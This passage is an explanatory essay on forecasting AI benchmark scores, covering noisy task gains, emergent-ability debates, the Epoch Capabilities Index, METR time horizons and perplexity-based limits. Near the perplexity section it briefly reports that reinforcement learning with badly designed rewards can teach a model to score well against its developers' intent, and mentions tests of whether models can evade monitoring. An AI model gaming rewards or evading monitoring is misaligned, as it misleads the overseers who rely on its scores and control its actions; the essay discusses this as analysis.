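With this much noise, even perfectly correlated true gains would show a measured correlation of only 0.5. PaLM's R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2, though one commenter noted that the PaLM gains seemed positively related. In this example, a measured correlation of 0.2 would mean a true correlation of 0.55. Nobody knows the real size of the errors in Vance's data, so 0.55 isn't an estimate for PaLM. But it shows that an R² near zero is compatible with a fair amount of real predictability, which a forecaster could recover with better measurements.

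Vance's doubt about repeated cancellation is also somewhat weaker because the cancellation need not be exact. With 60 tasks, chance alone can move a correlation by up to about 0.25 in either direction, so −0.17 and 0.17 would both look like zero on a scatter plot. The comparisons also weren't independent, since three of the five main ones involved Gopher and the other two involved PaLM.

The independence assumption is only roughly true, because all three models answer the same questions. If a task's questions happen to be easy, all three scores come out too high. That shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the negative term is smaller than the full variance of e₂. Quirks of the medium model, such as Gopher's hypothetical trouble with arithmetic, make the term larger.

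### Why the same progress produces different gains

Noise isn't even necessary. Gains can be erratic when every score is exact and every task follows the same S-curve.

Suppose three models have abilities of −2, 0 and 2, and three tasks have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 on the same scale. The log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty, so a model of ability 0 has log-odds of 0 on a task of difficulty 0, which is a score of 50%.

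| Task | Small model | Medium model | Large model | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (−2) | 50% | 88% | 98% | 38 | 10 |
| Middling (0) | 12% | 50% | 88% | 38 | 38 |
| Hard (2) | 2% | 12% | 50% | 10 | 38 |

The correlation between the two columns of gains is −0.5. A forecaster who assumed the last gain would repeat would predict 126% for the easy task and 22% for the hard one. Every gain in the table is exactly 2 in log-odds, but the easy task has reached the flat top of its curve, while the hard task has just left the flat bottom.

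Several commenters on Vance's post made this argument in words. One of them divided each task's history into floundering, fast learning and a plateau. Two successive gains are both large only if the medium model is partway through the fast learning stage. If that stage is usually short compared with the gap between model sizes (Gopher's last step was a fortyfold increase), this will rarely happen, and the overall correlation will be close to zero. Models spaced more closely in size would show where each task is on its curve.

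The S-curve cannot be the whole explanation, because it implies that converting scores to log-odds should make gains more predictable, and Vance found that it did not. Another commenter calculated that if tasks improve at different speeds, the correlation in log-odds should be positive. Measurement error is the most likely reason it wasn't. Log-odds magnify errors near the floor and the ceiling. On a task with 100 questions, the standard error in log-odds is 0.2 for a score of 50% but 0.46 for a score of 5%. Guessing also distorts the results. A model that knows nothing scores 25% on a four-option test, which converts to log-odds of −1.1, as if it had some ability. Measuring gains by the reduction in the logarithm of the error rate did show a stronger relationship in the Gopher data, but Vance suspected regression to the mean there as well.

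Forecasters can learn more from a task's current score than from its latest gain. A task at 88% cannot gain another 38 points, but a task at 12% might if its score has started to rise.

### What averaging removes

A score of 50% on a task with 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A gain is the difference between two such scores, so its standard error is larger, about 7 points if the two errors are independent. A real improvement of 5 points could therefore easily look like a decline.

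Averaging 60 such tasks divides the standard error by √60, to about 0.65 points. The error in a gain falls to about 0.9 points, so a 5-point improvement is easy to distinguish from noise. Averaging also smooths out the S-curves. In the table above, single tasks gain either 10 or 38 points at each step, but the average score rises by 29 points each time, from 21% to 50% and then to 79%. The average climbs steadily as long as the suite contains tasks of many difficulties, because hard tasks start to improve quickly as easy ones level off.

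Averaging across tasks does not reduce errors that all the tasks share. If a training run goes badly, the model may be worse at everything, and its average score will fall as much on 6,000 questions as on 100.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, tested how much averaging helps in practice. Owen collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, whose compute (the amount of calculation used in training) varied by a factor of about 100,000. He then ran backtests, in which he hid the results of the models trained with more compute, fit an S-curve to the rest and checked how well the curve predicted the hidden results. Predictions of a suite's average score across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points.

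Results on single tasks were much less predictable. More than half could be predicted with an error below 10%, but the rest included some very large misses, especially among tasks scored as multiple choice. A forecaster predicting one task will usually be roughly right but occasionally completely wrong, so the forecast needs long tails. The single-task predictions still beat both chance and a simple baseline of each task's average score. Epoch AI's explanation for results like Vance's is that analyses with only a few models miss a relationship that shows up in a longer series.

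The 6-point error for suite averages is far larger than sampling error could produce across so many questions, so most of it must come from elsewhere, such as the choice of curve or real differences between models trained with the same compute. The error also grew as the predictions reached further ahead. When every model in the data scored near the floor, the curve was little help in predicting the steep rise.

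### Filling gaps and predicting beyond the data

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) also used BIG-bench, but in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* they reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Vance's. They gathered 56,143 results from 51 models in six families, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM. Each result included the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. They trained a small neural network on a random 90% of the results and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions had an R² above 0.95 and a typical error below 5 points.

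This R² isn't comparable to Vance's 0.04, because Vance tried to predict gains, while Ye and colleagues predicted scores. Much of the variation in scores comes from some tasks being easier than others, and a crude formula that adds one number for the model and one for the task already reached 0.71. Similarly, a weather forecaster could predict the temperature on a random day of the year quite well from the month alone, without knowing whether tomorrow will be warmer than today.

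The hidden results were also gaps in a nearly complete table. If the table shows a model's scores on a task with one worked example and with three, its score with two is probably in between. Similarly, a model with 6 billion parameters probably scores between a smaller and a larger model from its family when both are in the data. Predicting results for a model larger than any in the table is harder, because S-curves that fit all the known results can diverge immediately beyond them.

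Ye and colleagues made the exercise harder in steps, and the R² fell as the hidden results moved further from the known ones:

| What the predictor had to predict | R² |
|---|---|
| Randomly hidden results | 0.95 |
| A group of model families on a group of tasks, with no results for that combination | 0.86 |
| The largest GPT-3 model, from all other results | 0.70 |
| The largest PaLM model, from all other results | 0.15 |

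The last two rows come closest to real forecasting. For the largest PaLM model, the typical error was 27 points, which is too large to be useful for most purposes. When the researchers gave the predictor a tenth of that model's results, the R² rose from 0.15 to 0.68. A few early scores from a new model can therefore help more than a long history of older scores in predicting the rest of its results.

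Data from other models also helped the network predict scores on tasks where they jump. One of the most predictable tasks was a form of modified arithmetic that researchers had listed as a leading example of a sudden jump. The jump already appeared in the data for other models or other numbers of worked examples, and the network could copy it. The network also predicted jumps that never happened.

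### Whether sudden jumps are real

A smooth S-curve can still be very steep. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeated an example from 2022 in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It listed 137 such abilities and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

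The jump in the addition example is less abrupt than it looks, because the three models are unevenly spaced in size. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters is roughly one doubling, while going from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. In log-odds, the score rose by about 1.9 per doubling over the first step and 1.0 per doubling over the second. Progress per doubling was therefore slower over the step where the percentage rose most, though a score of 1% is too uncertain for the exact figures to mean much.

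In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers created most of the jumps themselves by scoring answers harshly. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If the rule gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p⁵. Steady progress on single digits then turns into a late surge:

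| Chance of getting each digit right | Perfect five-digit answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column improves by the same amount each time. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. They also generated more test problems and found that small models that had seemed incapable were getting a few answers right. A model that correctly answers one problem in a thousand will usually score 0% on a test of 100 problems.

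They then looked at the jumps that others had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% of them occurred under two scoring rules, an exact match with the right answer and a multiple-choice mark that gives full credit or none. If the jumps came from the models, they should have appeared under many rules. Finally, the researchers produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

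Berti and colleagues are not convinced by the 2023 paper. They note that a model which answers 2,724 when the sum is 9,724 has only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000, so counting correct digits may reward answers that merely look right. They also point out that some of the paper's curves seem smooth because it plots them on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much space as one from 1% to 10%. Scores on a few tasks, including translation from French to English, jumped even under rules that give partial credit.

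Even if the 2023 argument were entirely right, it would only partly help forecasters. Exact answers matter in practice, since an accountant needs the whole sum to be correct. If a question counts only perfect answers, the score will rise sharply once the individual digits are accurate enough, whatever the reason. The argument does suggest that forecasters can look for early signs of that rise in partial scores, if somebody publishes them.

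Scores on multiple-choice tests turned out to be harder to make predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced, step by step, how these scores are calculated for five model families and twelve benchmarks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The evaluator takes the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them to add up to 100%, and counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

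On a set of school science questions, the raw probability of the right answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, that was true of only 40%, and of even fewer once the evaluator marked each answer right or wrong. The relationship weakens because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. A model that gives the right option 40% and each of three wrong options 20% answers correctly, but one that gives the right option 40% and a single wrong option 60% fails. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

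Unlike sampling error, these errors don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The 2024 paper also found that the Brier score, a gentler scoring rule that the 2023 paper had used to remove jumps, did not restore the lost connection with compute. This fits Owen's finding that multiple-choice tasks produced many of the largest prediction errors.

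### Luck in training

Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real but partly due to luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Those of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models succeeded and others failed badly, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

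Companies normally train one large model at each size, so they see only one draw from such a distribution. Suppose a successful run scores 70% and a failed one 10%, and the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The expected score rises smoothly, from 22% to 40% to 58%. But in the two most likely outcomes, each with a probability of 32%, the score jumps once from 10% to 70%, at either the medium model or the large one. There is also a 20% chance that the score will fall from one size to the next.

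Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU when they erased and retrained the last part of a small language model 80 times. With one mix of training data, some of the retrained models scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model three times as large succeeded every time. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure, so right-or-wrong scoring cannot be the only cause. But all of these models were tiny by current standards, and nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times to see whether its results split too.

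If they do, the usual median and 80% interval describe a forecast poorly. In the example above, the medium model's expected score is 40%, which it would almost never get. A forecaster who suspects a task behaves like this should give a 50% chance of a score near 70% and a 50% chance of one near 10%.

Other work supports parts of both positions. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Du and colleagues of three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On several tasks, including MMLU, scores stayed near chance until the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fell below a certain value. Scores then rose quickly, even under more lenient scoring rules. But when Sun and Wang examined thousands of publicly available models, they found no sharp jump with size on any of twelve common benchmarks. Both results can be true, because models with different designs and training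 data reach the threshold at different sizes, so a jump that each model may have gone through looks gradual across the group.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. Scores on the other 28 jumped, got worse, went up and down, varied wildly or showed no trend. The same test of common sense gave a clean trend in one study and an up-and-down one in another, where the researchers had used different settings, including the number of answer options. A forecaster therefore cannot rely on a list of "predictable tasks" when the test setup changes.

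*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task scores as a challenge, even with carefully built measures, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports one pattern that seems to hold fairly well. If models are trained on the same data and predict text equally well (that is, reach the same loss), they end up with the same abilities, whatever their size or design. This is more useful to a developer than to an outsider, who rarely knows what data a company used or how low the loss has fallen. It also doesn't predict which abilities go with a loss that no model has reached yet.

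Scores can still jump from one leading model to the next. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, but the later GPT-6 Astra did in every completed run. A setup error had given Astra some extra access at the start. The results count only complete break-ins, not partial progress, so the underlying skill may have grown more gradually than they suggest. But a forecaster who knew only Sol's score of zero could not have known whether the next model would solve the range or it would take several more years.

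## Choosing a measure that can be forecast

People who want to know how fast AI is improving can often choose which number to predict, such as the score on one task, an average over many tasks, or a single figure for a model's general ability. The number should change steadily enough to predict and still distinguish the best models at the deadline. It also has to be relevant to the decision or disagreement behind the question. These requirements conflict because the numbers that change most steadily tend to be the least related to the work people do.

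### Single tasks and suite averages

For the accounting firm, the bookkeeping benchmark is the right target even though its score is hard to predict. A general measure of AI ability would be easier to forecast, but the firm would then have to guess how well a model with that much general ability keeps books.

Single benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a five-year question will probably outlast its benchmark. Scores on one benchmark reveal little about when scores on another will start to rise. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a speech recognition test. In 2013, the test's past scores might have supported an estimate of its 2015 score, but nobody could have learned from them that reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016.

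An average over a suite is steadier, but it depends on which tests the suite contains. Suppose a suite has two tests, and the best model scores 90% on one and 50% on the other, averaging 70%. If the maintainers replace the nearly saturated test with a harder one on which the model scores 10%, the average drops to 30% although the model is the same. If they keep the old test, half of the suite will soon fail to distinguish the best models. Averages are also comparable only if every model has taken every test, which is rare.

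### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around both problems by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score follows an S-curve:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

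A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, as in the earlier example with three tasks. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability grows. The curve is steep if all the problems are about equally hard, and gentle if the benchmark mixes easy problems with very hard ones.

For example, OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics benchmark that imitates a US school competition, has a difficulty of 138 and a slope of 0.3. FrontierMath, another mathematics benchmark, has a difficulty of 156 and a slope of 0.17. These are round numbers that roughly match Epoch AI's data.

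| Model's ability | Expected score, OTIS Mock AIME | Expected score, FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 8% | 1% |
| 140 | 65% | 6% |
| 150 | 97% | 27% |
| 160 | over 99% | 66% |

The real scores are fairly close. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an index score of 130, got 7% on the easier benchmark and 1% on the harder one. GPT-5 on its highest setting, with an index score just under 150, got 91% and 27%. Between 130 and 140, nearly all the visible progress is on the easier benchmark, and above 150 nearly all of it is on the harder one. The index rises by 10 points at each step, so a forecaster can track a single trend through a period that neither benchmark covers alone.

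The curves can also predict a score that nobody has measured. Grok 4, a model from xAI, got 12% on FrontierMath, which implies an ability of about 144 and an expected score of 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, an easier benchmark. Its actual score was 84%. The same calculation is less accurate for GPT-5 mini on its medium setting, which got 19% on FrontierMath. The curves predict 94% on OTIS Mock AIME, but the model got 78%. The real index draws on dozens of benchmarks, so one odd result affects it less.

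Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so the computer starts with the same values for every model and every benchmark, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of a complete table. The method works with missing scores as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common, and they dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

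The index's units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting them by comparing familiar models. They found that the best models improved in a year by about as much as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and that this pace had been roughly steady, which makes the index attractive to forecasters.

Because Epoch AI estimates everything together, new data can change old scores. One set of its results puts OpenAI's o3 at 144, just below the 90% range that Epoch AI gives for it elsewhere. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially uncertain, because when every model scores near zero, it is hard to tell a hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty in such cases. Different organizations can calculate different versions of the index. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких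 исследовательских задач* (2026), says OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in Epoch AI's own version over a longer period. A forecasting question should therefore specify whose index it uses.

### How much one number leaves out

A single ability score makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI checked this by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Benchmarks on the same subject agreed about as well as benchmarks on different subjects, with medians of 0.68 and 0.79, though Epoch AI contradicts itself about which is which.

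For many forecasts, though, 0.73 is too high. As Epoch AI notes, almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, which raises the correlation. Forecasters usually care about a few leading models of about the same age, and benchmarks are more likely to rank those differently. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude models did better than the paper's index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the companies train for different skills.

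Models with nearly the same index score can differ widely on a particular test. In November 2026, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, which no model met on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index with nearly the same score, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable was 17 points ahead. If a single number were enough to describe ability, their expected scores would have been nearly equal, whatever the test's difficulty and slope.

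This test covers one organization's work, and another organization might find a smaller gap or a gap in the other direction. Still, a buyer choosing between two leading models would learn little from the index. It is much better suited to questions about how fast the best models are improving in general.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. Its appeal is that most people can picture a task that takes an expert two hours but wouldn't know what an index score of 160 means.

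METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate, which falls from near 100% on short tasks toward 0% on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

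In METR's original measurements, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A logistic curve through those two points implies the following:

| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
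| 8 hours | 26% |

A model's time horizon at an 80% success rate is more than five times shorter than at 50%, so a forecasting question has to specify the success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

The 50% is an average over tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The hours measure how long people need for a task, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

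The time horizon appeals to forecasters mainly because its trend is long and fairly regular. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time horizons also agree well with the index. In Ho and colleagues' data, index scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

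Doubling the human time, however, does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, while outside that range the usual assumption held up fairly well. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range may be a quirk of the tasks.

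### Running out of long tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails often enough on some of the tasks. By late 2025, the best models were failing on too few tasks. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It warned that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5 hours.

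In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 came down to about 12 hours. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. The new tasks also changed results for models that had not changed themselves:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
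|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| 50% time horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Progress since 2023 looks about a quarter faster in the new version, so anyone forecasting a time horizon should state which version they mean.

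The extra tasks were soon not enough to measure new models precisely. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, counted 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

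Because there are so few long tasks, training for particular skills can also distort the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range that mattered most at the time, and that most of these involved cybersecurity or machine learning. AI companies train models in both areas anyway. Solving one or two more of the 14 tasks would have raised a model's time horizon significantly.

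In May 2026, METR could say only that the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. The question of whether any model would reach 20 hours by June could not have been answered, even though the model might well have got there. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the result as success on some tasks of "roughly 16 hours". That figure was the limit of the test, but readers could easily mistake it for a measurement of the model.

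### The update of 20 November 2026

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

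Much of the difference between the original doubling time of seven months and the new one of 3.6 months depends on which years the trend covers. In version 1.1, METR had already found a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The new figure, about 110 days, lies between the two, so by itself it doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months instead of seven, which is close to METR's later figure for the years since 2023.

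Whether a model's time horizon has reached a working week also depends on how long people would need for the new tasks. Timing professionals on jobs that last weeks is slow and expensive, and the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. If every estimate is double the true length, the time horizon is too long as well, but the doubling time among models tested on those tasks hardly changes. If the estimates get worse as tasks get longer, the doubling time is wrong too. Forecasters should probably trust the doubling time more than a finding that the time horizon has reached a working week.

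The models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts, more easily when a program can check the answer than when success is a matter of opinion or takes months to become clear. A forecast of the time horizon is therefore mostly about work that a program can check.

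### Perplexity

All the measures so far require somebody to keep writing harder tasks. Perplexity requires only text. Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts each next word. It gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. Its log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss, is the average of −ln(probability), in this case (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69)/3 = 0.92. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.5, which means the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.5 equally likely words. Lower is better. (Real models predict tokens rather than whole words.)

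In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity as a basis for shared limits on how capable AI may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures for its models back to GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

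Perplexity has no guessing floor and no all-or-nothing scoring, so small improvements show up in it directly, but it is much harder to tell which abilities come with a given value. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Pachocki as saying that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results when OpenAI began giving it open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

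Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's figures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it because it does not measure what a model learns afterward through reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures behind this argument. The scores in the last column come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

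| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same perplexity but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the best perplexity of the four, yet it scores 12 points below o3 on the index, which is about ten months of progress at 14 points a year. A limit based on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

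Other data suggest that this was not limited to OpenAI's models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anybody can download. Among models with the same perplexity, index scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for leading private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a forecaster who looked only at perplexity would miss about half the progress.

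Kaplan also argues that perplexity is easy to game once there is a limit on it. A company near the limit could leave its pretrained model unchanged and put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to score well instead of doing what its developers want. He would rather combine several safeguards, including benchmarks of the finished model, such as the index, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Gaming matters to forecasters too, because a trend from years when nobody had a reason to manipulate a measure may not continue once somebody does.

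Perplexity is also awkward to use in a public question. Companies split text into tokens differently and test on different texts, so their figures are not directly comparable. The 0.819 that Microsoft reported for its MAI-2 Base model can be compared with OpenAI's figures because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text and both companies split text into tokens the same way. For most other models, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes.

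### Whether predictable measures say anything about real work

The sharpest criticism of these measures concerns the time horizon. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, because programs score the tasks automatically, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers.

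In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects the premise that the time a person needs for a task measures its difficulty. For example, copying out a long ledger takes hours but isn't hard, while a chess problem that a master solves in a minute may be very hard.

METR concedes much of this. It notes that its human testers lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project, so its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours for a new hire. It also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. But METR argues that the trend may hold even where the level does not. In other fields, it found longer or shorter time horizons but similar exponential growth. Fithian also partly answers Marcus by showing that the time humans take on METR's tasks does predict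 how hard AI will find them, except for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

By late 2026, critics could compare the benchmark with records of actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often AI agents inside the company completed research tasks on their own. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from drawing a METR-style curve through those figures, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

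| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points gives only a crude estimate, especially for the 80% level, which lies far outside the range of the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrived at 16 minutes for 80% success after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about 9 minutes. He calculates that time horizons inferred from index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing.

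Differences in expertise explain some of that gap. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose work set METR's times, and dividing by ten leaves a factor of three or four. His comparison also uses time horizons that people inferred from the index rather than ones METR measured. They inferred them with the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling.

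The difference in growth rates is harder to explain. In the table, the 50% time horizon doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% time horizon barely changes. One reason may be that agents' success inside OpenAI depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If agents often fail at some kinds of work even when the task is short, their overall success rate will stay below 80% for all but the shortest tasks, however much they improve on long ones.

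OpenAI's figures also have a flaw, because staff choose which tasks to give the agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have chosen different tasks as the models improved. If they gave the agents harder ones, the success rates understate the progress. A benchmark avoids this by keeping its tasks fixed.

Naam is therefore right that a time horizon of a week doesn't mean an AI can reliably do a week of ordinary work. Witkin goes too far in claiming that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark, since success on real research tasks of 2 to 4 hours doubled in seven months while the benchmark was also rising fast. Someone who cares about real work can forecast the benchmark to estimate the direction and rough speed of progress, then separately estimate, with less certainty, how much of that progress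 carries over to the work in question.

The table matches the measures to the purposes they suit best.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI can do a particular job | A benchmark or trial made of tasks from that job | Scores move erratically and may soon saturate |
| Following one field for a year or two | The average of a fixed suite | Replacing saturated tests breaks the series |
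| Following general progress over several years | The Epoch Capabilities Index | It hides differences between leading models, and old scores can change |
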